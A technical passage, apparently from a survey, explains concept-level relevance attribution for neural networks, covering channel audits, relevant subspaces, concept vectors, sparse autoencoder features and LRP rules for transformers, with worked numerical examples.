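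However, similar vectors don't guarantee similar roles. For example, the stripes of a zebra and a striped fish may be close in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may treat them very differently. The button and keyboard channels present the same problem.

### Auditing the evidence for a class

An audit with SemanticLens starts with a list of concepts that a network should use for a class and a list of concepts that it shouldn't. For "ox", the first list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the second included palm trees and watermarks. Each neuron gets a score for its best match on each list. The researchers plot these scores, with each neuron as a dot whose size shows its relevance for the class.

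The researchers found that the ResNet-50 relied on palm trees, carts and Indian people, as well as horns and fur, to recognize oxen. These all appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen, many of which show farmers at work. Some of the neurons matched nothing on the lists, so the researchers looked at the example images to work out what those neurons represented. An audit can therefore point to unexpected concepts, but a person still has to name them.

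The size of a dot shows the neuron's highest relevance in any test image. This brings out concepts that matter in only a few images, which an average would hide. But one odd image can also make a neuron look important for the whole class.

To find out whether these concepts could mislead the network, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox, and compared the pictures' "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When a generated picture contained only one of the three concepts, the scores were easy to tell apart, with an AUC above 0.98. When it contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and the network ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half the pictures, which shows that it had learned to use the concepts as a shortcut.

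The researchers repeated the audit for 26 other classes. In every one, some relevant neurons matched background or misleading concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". How serious this is depends partly on the lists, since a neuron for a legitimate feature missing from them will count as unaligned. A polysemantic neuron may also count as unaligned, because its vector is an average over different kinds of images. For example, if half of a neuron's images have one vector and half have a perpendicular one, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each.

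### A test on skin cancer images

The same researchers examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They replaced the general CLIP model with one trained on images of skin lesions. They looked for the signs that dermatologists use, such as asymmetry and ragged borders, and for irrelevant features that earlier studies had reported. The network had learned several of the medical signs, but it also used reddish skin and blue plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, and measuring rulers as slight evidence for it.

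The researchers then tried two repairs. In the first, they removed the 40 neurons they had linked to irrelevant features, out of 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they retrained the network after removing the affected images and pasting artificial rulers, plasters and red tints onto random training images. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on images without such features, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

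Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the irrelevant features. With the 40 neurons removed, adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma images by more than 20%, so the remaining neurons evidently still responded to the colour. A search that finds many of a concept's neurons can therefore diagnose a problem without finding everything that would have to change to fix it.

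### Measuring how clear a channel is

SemanticLens also estimates how easily a person could interpret a channel. Its clarity score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the channel's example images. To score polysemanticity, it splits the examples into two clusters and measures how far apart the clusters are. Both scores depend on the examples with the highest activations, so a channel with one dominant meaning and a rarer second one could still appear clear.

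In online studies with more than 218 participants, human judgements correlated with these scores at above 0.74. For the similarity between two concepts, agreement depended on which model produced the vectors, and was generally higher with newer and more capable versions of CLIP. The choice of model can therefore change which channels SemanticLens rates as similar.

The scores can also be used to compare networks. ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Small ResNets had more polysemantic neurons than large ones, which had more redundant neurons. Penalizing activations during training, which leaves fewer neurons active at once, improved clarity and reduced polysemanticity and redundancy. The transformer results need some caution because CRP wasn't available for these networks at the time, so the researchers used enlarged activation maps to crop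 the example images instead.

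## From channels to directions and subspaces

Channels are convenient units because software can easily mask them, but training doesn't force a network to keep one concept in each channel. CRP can also filter relevance by a direction, which is a fixed mixture of channels, or by a subspace, which contains every mixture of several directions. Someone then has to choose the mixtures, and the choice affects every relevance score.

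### When a channel is the wrong unit

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports polysemantic neurons in ResNets trained on ImageNet, including one that responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes and another that responds to lipstick and wild boar. If such a neuron receives 5% of the relevance for a prediction, the score doesn't show which of the two meanings the network used. A conditional heatmap may show this for one photograph, but an average over a dataset combines the relevance from both meanings.

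A network can also spread one concept over several channels. Listing all of them in a condition set works if each channel serves only that concept. If the channels also serve other concepts, the mask cannot separate them, because it lets through either all of a channel's relevance or none of it. Many researchers expect such sharing to be common because they think networks represent more concepts than they have channels and so reuse the channels in different combinations. They call this superposition.

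Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, describe single neurons as easy to score but often too simple to represent a concept. Most methods now represent a concept as a vector with one weight for each channel. In a layer with 512 channels, the activations at one position in the image are a point in a space with 512 axes, one per channel. A concept vector is a direction in that space and doesn't have to align with any axis.

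### A layer that changes nothing

To be masked, a direction must have its own value somewhere in the network. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) achieve this by adding a virtual layer that rotates the activations into new coordinates and then back.

The rotation is an orthogonal matrix U, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The columns form blocks U_1, …, U_K, one for each concept. A block with one column defines a direction, and a block with several columns defines a subspace. If a is the list of activations, the coordinates that belong to concept k are

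h_k = U_kᵀ a

and the second half of the virtual layer puts the activations back together:

a′ = Σ_k U_k h_k = U Uᵀ a = a

The last step holds because U Uᵀ is the identity matrix for any orthogonal U. The layers above receive the same activations as before, so the prediction doesn't change. But in the middle of the virtual layer, each concept has separate values, which the software can mask as CRP masks channels.

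To score a concept, LRP first passes the output score down to the restored activations, where channel j receives R_j. Concept k contributed h_k · (U_k)_j to that channel's activation, where (U_k)_j is the j-th row of the block. The basic LRP rule divides R_j in proportion to these contributions:

R_k = Σ_j [h_k · (U_k)_j / a_j] R_j

Chormai and colleagues collect the ratios in what they call the context vector c, with

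c_j = R_j / a_j

for every active channel and c_j = 0 for the rest. Substituting c_j and moving the sum inside gives R_k = h_k · Σ_j (U_k)_j c_j, or

R_k = (U_kᵀ a) · (U_kᵀ c)

The first factor measures how strongly the concept is present, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to it. When the basic LRP rule matches input times gradient, as in a ReLU network without biases, c is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations.

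The concept scores add up to the relevance that entered the layer, because Σ_k R_k = aᵀ U Uᵀ c = a · c = Σ_j R_j. The equality holds for every orthogonal matrix U, including a random one, so conservation is no reason to prefer one set of concepts to another.

### One prediction, several sets of scores

If a layer has two channels with activations a = (3, 4) and context vector c = (1, −0.5), the channels receive relevances of 3 × 1 = 3 and 4 × (−0.5) = −2, which sum to 1.

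Now rotate the axes so that the first direction is (0.6, 0.8). Its activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and its response is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2, so its relevance is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), has an activation of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and therefore no relevance. Other rotations give other scores:

| Pair of directions | Relevance of the first | Relevance of the second | Total |
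|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the channels | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, −0.97) | 3.30 | −2.30 | 1 |

The first row suggests that the network combined strong evidence for the class with strong evidence against it, while the second suggests a single piece of weak evidence. Both rows describe the same prediction correctly, so the contribution assigned to a concept depends on the other concepts in the set as well as on the propagation rules. Choosing between the rows requires other evidence, such as clearer example images.

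Chormai and colleagues show that if the context vector c is a positive multiple of the activation vector a, no concept gets a negative score under any rotation. The scores still depend on the rotation. When a and c both equal (3, 4), the channels score 9 and 16, while the directions in the second row score 25 and 0.

A subspace score is less arbitrary in one respect, because it doesn't depend on which basis is chosen within the subspace. Rotating the columns within a block leaves U_k U_kᵀ unchanged, so the block's total relevance stays the same.

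The restricted pass continues downwards from the chosen block. Channel j receives a_j times the j-th entry of U_k U_kᵀ c. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the two channels receive 0.36 and 0.64. The perpendicular direction has an activation of exactly zero, so the basic rule would divide by zero. If the activations shift very slightly, this direction passes about 2.64 to the first channel and −2.64 to the second. These values nearly cancel, so a concept with almost no total relevance can still produce a heatmap with strong red and blue areas.

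### Finding the most relevant directions

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to simplify data, finds the directions along which activations are largest or vary most. The network may ignore those directions. Chormai and colleagues replace size with relevance in their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which looks for the d-dimensional subspace with the highest average relevance:

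maximise E[(Uᵀ a) · (Uᵀ c)] subject to Uᵀ U = I

Here U contains only the d columns of the subspace, and E is an average over activations from many images of one class. The solution needs no trial and error. It consists of the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues of the matrix

E[a cᵀ + c aᵀ]

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or flips without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each eigenvector's average relevance is half its eigenvalue. If c equals a, the method becomes PCA without the usual first step of subtracting the mean.

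For the two-channel example, the matrix has rows (6, 2.5) and (2.5, −4), and its eigenvalues are about 6.59 and −4.59. PRCA therefore chooses the direction in the last row of the table, which has a relevance of 3.30, compared with 1 for the whole prediction. It collects as much positive evidence as it can in one direction and leaves the negative evidence in the other.

The same happens in real networks. In a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, Chormai and colleagues found that the first PRCA direction had an average relevance of 13.63, while the whole layer had 11.47. The remaining directions therefore had a combined relevance of about −2. The first PCA direction had a relevance of 1.81, and the best single channel had 0.97.

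To check whether the chosen direction reflects the evidence the network uses, they computed a heatmap from that direction alone and deleted patches of the image, most relevant first. The table shows the area under the curve of the class score as patches are deleted, where lower is better. ResNet-18 was trained to classify scenes, and the other two networks were trained on ImageNet.

| Basis of the heatmap | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
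|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA was the best of the four ways to pick one direction, but its lead on ResNet-18 was well within the error bars of up to 0.42. On VGG-16 it also beat the whole-layer heatmap. Chormai and colleagues think the negative evidence in the whole-layer heatmap hides some mildly relevant features. On the other two networks, the whole-layer heatmap was slightly better.

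They also applied PRCA to manipulated explanations. An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that the class score stays the same but the heatmap looks like one for an unrelated picture. For 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, the part of the manipulated heatmap that came through the first PRCA direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the attacker's target. Adding more directions made the target reappear. The most relevant direction was less sensitive to the attack, although this test covered only one class and one layer.

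### Separating several concepts

PRCA gathers evidence together. To separate it, Chormai and colleagues developed disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which divides the whole space into K subspaces. It starts from the positive part of each subspace's relevance for data point n:

R⁺_(k,n) = max(0, (U_kᵀ a_n) · (U_kᵀ c_n))

and then maximises a combination of two averages over all orthogonal matrices U:

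maximise M^0.5_k M²_n [R⁺_(k,n)]

M^p stands for a generalised mean, which raises each number to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. The inner mean runs over the data points and the outer one over the subspaces.

The pairs (0, 4) and (2, 2) show why the powers differ. They have the same ordinary average, but with p = 2 their means are about 2.83 and 2, so the inner mean favours a subspace that is highly relevant in some places and irrelevant in others. With p = 0.5 their means are 1 and 2, so the outer mean favours a division that gives every subspace a fair amount of relevance, where otherwise one subspace could receive nearly all of it.

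This problem has no direct solution. The software starts from a random orthogonal matrix, changes it slightly to raise the objective and restores its orthogonality:

U ← U (Uᵀ U)^(−1/2)

The procedure repeats these two steps 5,000 times. The result depends on the starting point, so the researchers ran it three times and kept the best outcome. For each class, they used activations from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. On one graphics card, three runs took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. Once the subspaces exist, an explanation needs one conditional pass per subspace.

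For VGG-16's "basketball" class, DRSA produced four heatmaps that mostly marked the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. The ordinary heatmap mixed all four. Nobody had labelled these parts, but a person had to name them from the heatmaps.

A second patch-deletion test checked the division into four by removing the top patches from all four heatmaps in parallel. A method did well if its heatmaps highlighted different important areas. One baseline, DSA, is the same method but uses activations instead of the context vector. Another used concepts learned from labelled images, taken from the methods NetDissect for VGG-16 and IBD for ResNet-18.

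| Division of the layer | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Concepts from labelled images | 3.36 | – | 2.57 |
| DSA (activations only) | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Dividing the layer into random subspaces lowers the score on VGG-16 from 5.97 to 4.07, which is more than half of DRSA's gain. DRSA, which uses relevance where DSA uses activation, clearly outperforms DSA on VGG-16, but it has no lead on NFNet-F0, and its lead on ResNet-18 is smaller than the error bars. The advantage mostly persisted in other VGG-16 layers and with 2, 8 or 16 subspaces.

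The test also gives credit only for separating concepts that occupy different parts of the image. The colour and shape of the Northern Flicker's red stripe are different concepts, but their heatmaps would cover the same pixels, so a method that separated them perfectly would score little higher. Such cases were part of the original motivation for CRP.

### Shared concepts in six butterflies

The basketball subspaces belong to a single class, but Chormai and colleagues also fitted one set of eight subspaces to six ImageNet butterfly classes, using 125 training images of each and the more accurate NFNet-F0. They counted a subspace as specific to a class if the top quarter of that class's images had relevance scores for it above the level exceeded by only 15% of all the butterfly images. Comparing averages instead could miss a pattern that shows in only some photographs of a species.

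This rule produced ten matches, with six subspaces matching one class each and two matching two. A subspace for white dots was relevant for both monarchs and admirals. Another, for the monarch's orange and black wings, separated the two classes, and a third responded to the admiral's orange band. Ringlets and sulphurs shared a subspace for yellow surfaces, while another responded to the dotted pattern on the ringlet's wings. These results resemble a table of average channel relevances, but each row is a group of directions chosen because the network used them.

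The user still has to choose the layer, the number of subspaces and their sizes. Eight subspaces can show at most eight separate patterns, and using a different set of classes would divide the same layer differently.

### Directions from labelled examples

A user who already has a concept in mind can learn its direction from examples. The best-known such direction is the concept activation vector (CAV) from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find one for sticking plasters, the user records a layer's activations for skin photographs with and without a plaster, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights form the CAV, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets.

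The original application tests sensitivity, or whether the output would rise if the activations moved a little along the vector. Sensitivity doesn't depend on how much of the concept the image contains. Placing a vector h of length 1 in a virtual layer gives a relevance that combines both:

R_h = (h · a)(h · c)

For h = (0.6, 0.8) in the two-channel example, the presence is 5, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the relevance is 1.

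Some published CAV heatmaps show where a concept is present but not whether the network used it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) starts LRP from the products a_j h_j, here 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. This applies CRP's activation seeding to a direction. It suits the paper's purpose of finding plasters, rulers and pacemakers in medical images.

The choice of layer also matters. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), the heatmaps for plasters come from an early layer of VGG-16, those for skin markers from a somewhat later layer, and those for rulers from one of the last convolutional layers. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers and entangled with other concepts. The choice of images without the concept can also substantially change what a vector means.

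A classifier may also rely on something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the heatmap for a "building" vector strongly marked the upper left corner of a picture, possibly because the classifier was detecting sky. Averaging the activations over all positions before training reduced this effect. The paper also spreads the classifier's constant term over the heatmap, because the map can otherwise have the same sign everywhere.

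### How fitting changes the direction

Even with perfect labels, the best direction for recognising a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a plaster raises the first channel by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while bright lighting raises both equally. The plaster's direction is (1, 0). A classifier does better with (1, −1), even though the plaster doesn't affect the second channel, because subtracting that channel cancels the effect of the lighting.

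Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's direction a filter and the concept's own direction a pattern. They estimate the pattern from the covariance between each channel's activation and the label t, which is 1 with the concept and −1 without it:

h_pattern = cov[a, t] / var[t]

For such two-valued labels, this direction points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. The formula does not favor directions that cancel out the lighting.

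The pattern and the filter also receive different relevance. If the activations are (5, 4) and the context vector is (1, −0.5), the layer's total relevance is 3. The pattern (1, 0) receives a relevance of 5. The filter, scaled to length 1, has a presence of 0.71 and a sensitivity of 1.06, so it receives only 0.75.

Pahde and colleagues tested patterns and filters on data where they could measure the true direction. They added timestamps to skin images, brightened X-rays of hands and generated artificial birds in which one part determined the species. They found the true direction by comparing an image's activations with and without the feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, patterns matched that direction better, while filters were better at separating images with the feature from images without it.

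To classify the artificial birds, the network had to use the part that defined the species. Patterns scored perfectly for sensitivity to that part in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filters understated the network's dependence on it. In ResNet-18, all the vectors did equally well. A filter is therefore reasonable for finding images that contain a concept, but a pattern is safer for measuring whether a network depends on that concept.

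### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

Directions combine channels, whereas *PURE* keeps the existing channels and separates the different uses of each one. It assumes that when a neuron has two meanings, such as dogs and mazes, different lower-layer neurons activate it for each.

The method collects the 100 images that activate neuron k most. For each image, it scores every neuron i in the layer below by its contribution to the activation A_k:

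R_i = A_i · ∂A_k / ∂A_i

This is a simple form of LRP that starts at the neuron, and its scores give the same kind of information as the first level of a composition graph. The software then groups the 100 lists of scores with k-means clustering. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron with its own example images, and a new image belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre.

Clustering the activations themselves is simpler, but activations reflect everything in the image. One neuron in the study responded to vegetation on the horizon. Its example images also contained aeroplanes or boats, so their activations differed even though the neuron was responding to the same thing. These objects contributed little to this neuron, so they had little effect on the lower-layer scores.

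Dreyer, Purelku and their co-authors cropped the example images to the relevant part and used CLIP to compare the crops. For neurons just below the output of three ResNets, PURE produced more uniform and better separated groups than clustering by activation. It did almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a separate image model. These results rely on similarity measured by models, not judged by people. The user also has to decide how many meanings to look for, and asking for two clusters will split even a neuron that has only one meaning.

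PURE also assigns each image to a single virtual neuron. That neuron receives all of the original neuron's relevance, so the total doesn't change. But if a photograph shows a dog in a maze, PURE has to assign all the relevance to either the dog or the maze, whereas a set of directions could divide it between the two.

### Sparse autoencoder features

An orthogonal matrix can provide at most as many directions as a layer has channels. If the network uses superposition, that may be too few. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a much larger set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into feature strengths z_i, and its decoder rebuilds x from the features' directions v_i:

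x = Σ_i z_i v_i + b + ε

Here b is a constant vector and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training balances keeping this error small against keeping few features active.

The context vector can score these features too. Multiplying both sides of the equation by c gives

x · c = Σ_i z_i (v_i · c) + b · c + ε · c

The left side is the layer's total relevance. Each term in the sum is the relevance of one feature, and the last two terms are the relevance of the constant and the error. The calculation conserves relevance exactly, as long as it keeps all these terms. If it drops the error, the remaining scores no longer add up to the relevance that entered the layer.

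A small reconstruction error can have a large relevance. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 3), with c = (1, −0.5) as before. The original relevance is 1, the reconstruction's is 1.5, and the error's is −0.5, which is half the original in magnitude. Reconstructing (3, 4) as (2, 2) leaves a larger error of (1, 2), but its relevance is 1 − 1 = 0. Researchers therefore need to measure the error's relevance as well as its size.

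Another option is to feed the reconstruction into the rest of the model in place of the real activations. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the combination a proxy for the original model. The reconstruction's features and constant then account for all the relevance at that layer, but they explain the proxy's output, not the original model's. In the example, if the layers above were linear, the proxy's output would be 1.5 instead of 1.

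The features' directions are also not perpendicular, so their scores depend on how the decomposition works. For example, the activations (3, 4) equal 0 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder formula scores each direction by its strength in this sum, which gives relevances of 0 and 1. Chormai and colleagues' formula for concept vectors that aren't perpendicular instead measures presence by projecting the activations onto each vector, and adjusts the responses so that the vectors still rebuild the activations. It gives the same two directions relevances of 4.125 and −3.125, which also add up to 1.

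### Attributing predictions to these features

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the final summary vector of CLIP's image network, allowing 64 features to be active for each picture. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the match between a picture and a text:

R_i = z_i · ∂y / ∂z_i

where y is the cosine similarity of the two. This approximates the drop in y from deleting the feature. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, deleting features in this order lowered the match faster than five alternatives, including a ranking by activation and the size of each feature's direction.

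These scores rank the features but don't divide the match score y among them. CLIP normalises the vector before comparing the picture with the text, so doubling every activation leaves y unchanged. As a result, the scores of all the features, the constant and the error add up to zero instead of y. LRP needs special rules for normalisation, as it does for attention, to avoid this kind of result.

The features were more varied than PCA directions, with 5,363 different automatic labels against fewer than 500. But most were hard to interpret, judging by how little each feature's example images resembled one another. Features with stronger activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75, so the most relevant features are easier to interpret than a random sample of the autoencoder's features.

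Dreyer and colleagues used the scores to find a feature for reddish colour in a skin-lesion classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. The scores suggested that the classifier treated red as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the test images confirmed this, lowering accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raising accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

The location of a feature's strongest activation can be as misleading as a channel's. In vision transformers, attention moves information between distant parts of an image, so a feature may be most active far from what caused it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced features in CLIP back to the image with a version of LRP for attention. One feature, labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the relevance pointed to spilled pills. The feature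 became active only when the image also contained a frowning face.

The researchers looked for such mismatches in the first 100 features of each layer. The mismatches were rare in the early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. When the researchers started with a blank image and added patches in order of relevance, the feature recovered much faster than when they first added the patches where it had been most active. These heatmaps start at the feature, so explaining a prediction also requires a pass from the model's output to the feature.

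## Transformers and language models

The propagation rules above suit layers that add weighted inputs and then apply a simple function such as a ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, also multiply computed values by one another and rescale vectors to a standard size. Researchers needed new rules for these operations to use CRP on transformers.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, or an image into square patches, and represents each as a vector. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each module adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A language model uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

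### Where the older rules fail

Attention modules consist of several heads. For each token, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can see, which gives each of those tokens a score x_i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

A_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_k exp(x_k)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors:

O = Σ_i A_i V_i

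A convolutional layer's weights are the same for every image, so all the relevance can go to the activations, but in an attention head the weights A_i and the values V_i both depend on the input. Applying the ordinary rule to each factor while treating the other as fixed distributes the full relevance twice.

Softmax causes a different problem. If all the scores are zero, each of N tokens still gets a weight of 1/N, so part of the output doesn't come from the scores.

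Normalization layers divide each token's vector by a measure of its size, so multiplying the inputs by the gradient gives scores that add up to nearly zero, as it did for CLIP's match score. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues identified attention heads and normalization as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. They treated the attention weights and the divisor as constants, which restores conservation. Relevance then flows only through the values, so this approach can't score anything in the queries and keys.

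### The rules of AttnLRP

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules that also cover the queries and keys. They approximate each operation by a linear function near a chosen point, give each input the share of relevance that its linear term contributes, and treat any remainder as a bias.

For softmax, the approximation at the current scores gives

R(x_i) = x_i · (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_j R(A_j))

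The rest of the relevance stays with the bias, which accounts for the 1/N that softmax returns when every score is zero. Some earlier versions of LRP assigned all the relevance to the scores. A score of zero could then receive relevance, and the next rule applied had to divide by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such versions on the language model LLaMA 2, the relevances reached about 10^15, compared with values between −4 and 4 for AttnLRP.

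When two values are multiplied, each gets half the relevance. The product vanishes if either factor is zero, so neither has a stronger claim. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives the same answer when zero is the baseline. For the weighted sum in an attention head, the rule first divides the relevance among the terms A_i V_i and then halves each share:

R(A_i) = Σ_p [A_i V_ip / (2 O_p)] · R(O_p)

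Here p runs over the entries of the output vector. The rule for the values is the same, except that it adds up the shares from every token that attended to the value.

Achtibat and colleagues approximate normalization at zero, so the relevance passes through the division unchanged. This is equivalent to treating the divisor as a constant, which Ali and colleagues had introduced as a practical fix. Approximating at the current vector would leave more than 99% of the relevance in the bias.

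Activation functions also pass relevance on unchanged, and linear layers use the ε rule. In vision transformers, the ε rule produces noisy heatmaps, so most linear layers use the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. For a unit with a positive sum, it is

R_(i←j) = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ Σ_k z_kj⁺) × R_j

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and with a very large γ it becomes the z+ rule. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3 and −1, the basic rule returns 3 and −1, while γ = 1 gives 2.4 and −0.4. The best γ depends on the model, so users have to tune it.

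### One attention step worked by hand

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 5 and −5. The output is 4 − 1 = 3, and we give it a relevance of 3.

| Rule | Relevance of the two weights | Relevance of the two values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule for both factors | 4 and −1 | 4 and −1 | 6 |
| Weights treated as constants | 0 and 0 | 4 and −1 | 3 |
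| AttnLRP | 2 and −0.5 | 2 and −0.5 | 3 |

AttnLRP propagates the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax to the scores. Scores of 1.39 and 0, for example, produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first weight has a relevance of 2 and the two weights together have 1.5, the first score receives 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 1.5) ≈ 1.11, the second receives 0, and the remaining 0.39 goes to the bias. Each score is the product of a query and a key, and AttnLRP divides the score's relevance equally between them.

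Adding 1 to both scores wouldn't change the weights or the prediction, but the scores would then receive about 1.91 and −0.80. These still add up to 1.11, but the split between the two tokens depends on an offset that doesn't affect the output.

### Test results and later criticism

Achtibat and colleagues tested the heatmaps by deleting parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. A good heatmap makes the logit fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two curves, where higher is better, for an image classifier and for LLaMA 2 predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles:

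| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 |
| Constant weights, ε rule | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| Constant weights, γ rule | 6.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

For the image classifier, nearly all the improvement over the older LRP method came from the γ rule, and the new attention rules added little. The attention rules mattered more in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several feed-forward networks. When Mixtral answered questions about a text, the token with the highest AttnLRP relevance was part of the correct answer in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for the constant-weight method. Using AttnLRP's rules only for attention raised the figure to 70%. Adding them to the feed-forward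 networks, which also multiply two computed values, raised it to 78%, and adding them to the router raised it to 96%.

These results date from 2024, and later work has found problems with the rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that the product rule can give different relevances for two implementations of the same function. For example, linear attention, which has no softmax, can multiply the queries by the keys and then by the values, or multiply the keys by the values first. Both orders give the same output, but the rule halves the relevance at each product, so the queries, keys and values get shares of ¼, ¼ and ½ in the first order, and ½, ¼ and ¼ in the second.

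Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that the existing methods ignored positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. These methods therefore lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position, which breaks conservation.

### What can serve as a concept

CRP needs a unit that can serve as a channel. The most common choice in language models is a feed-forward neuron, one of the values between the two linear steps of a feed-forward network. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers used special rules only inside attention and omitted the feed-forward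 activation function, so they were poorly suited to scoring these neurons.

To make a conditional heatmap, the user masks the layer's other neurons as usual, then sums the relevance in each token's vector to get one number per token. In an image model, this gives one number per patch, or the pass can continue to the pixels. A neuron has a separate value at each token, so a condition can include it at every token, as CRP does with a channel across positions, or at only one.

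Relevance can also be assigned to larger units such as attention heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) propagated relevance only as far as the heads of a translation model, to rank them. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) continued the propagation through only the heads it had identified as important. CRP uses the same kind of mask, but this method produced a single, cleaner heatmap rather than a separate explanation for each head.

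Directions in the residual stream need a virtual layer like the one Chormai and colleagues used. Sparse autoencoder features can be masked in the same way once the reconstruction error has its own term. Between two blocks, all the information passes through the residual stream, so a complete set of directions there accounts for all the relevance. The neurons of one feed-forward layer account for only part of it, because the rest bypasses them through the skip connection.

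Ranking examples by relevance requires one more decision in a language model than in an image classifier. A language model predicts a next token at every position, so relevance could start from many different outputs for a single text. The user has to choose one, such as the token the model predicted, and then rank the texts by the neuron's total or highest relevance.

Few researchers have done this. Achtibat and colleagues still choose the texts that activate a neuron most and use relevance only to highlight the tokens that caused the activation. *CRANE* (2026) comes closer to RelMax by adding up each feed-forward neuron's relevance across a text's tokens to find neurons that a multilingual model depends on for a particular language.

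### A neuron for cold places

Achtibat and colleagues gave the small language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and the model continued it with "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to rank the feed-forward neurons by their relevance to this word. Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was one that stood out.

They then interpreted the neuron from its inputs and its outputs, which both pointed to the same concept. The Wikipedia texts that activated it most were about freezing temperatures and winter, and the heatmaps highlighted the words for cold. Its output weights, which show what it adds to the residual stream when it is active, favoured tokens such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

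For a prompt about children who love to eat sugar, the most relevant neuron was one for sweets. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and ran the ice bear prompt again. In the model's new output, ice bears lived in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

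This confirms that the neurons can steer the output toward their concepts. It is weaker evidence about how much the original answer depended on the cold neuron, because the researchers changed two neurons at once and pushed one of them well beyond its normal activity.

### Features that CLIP uses unexpectedly

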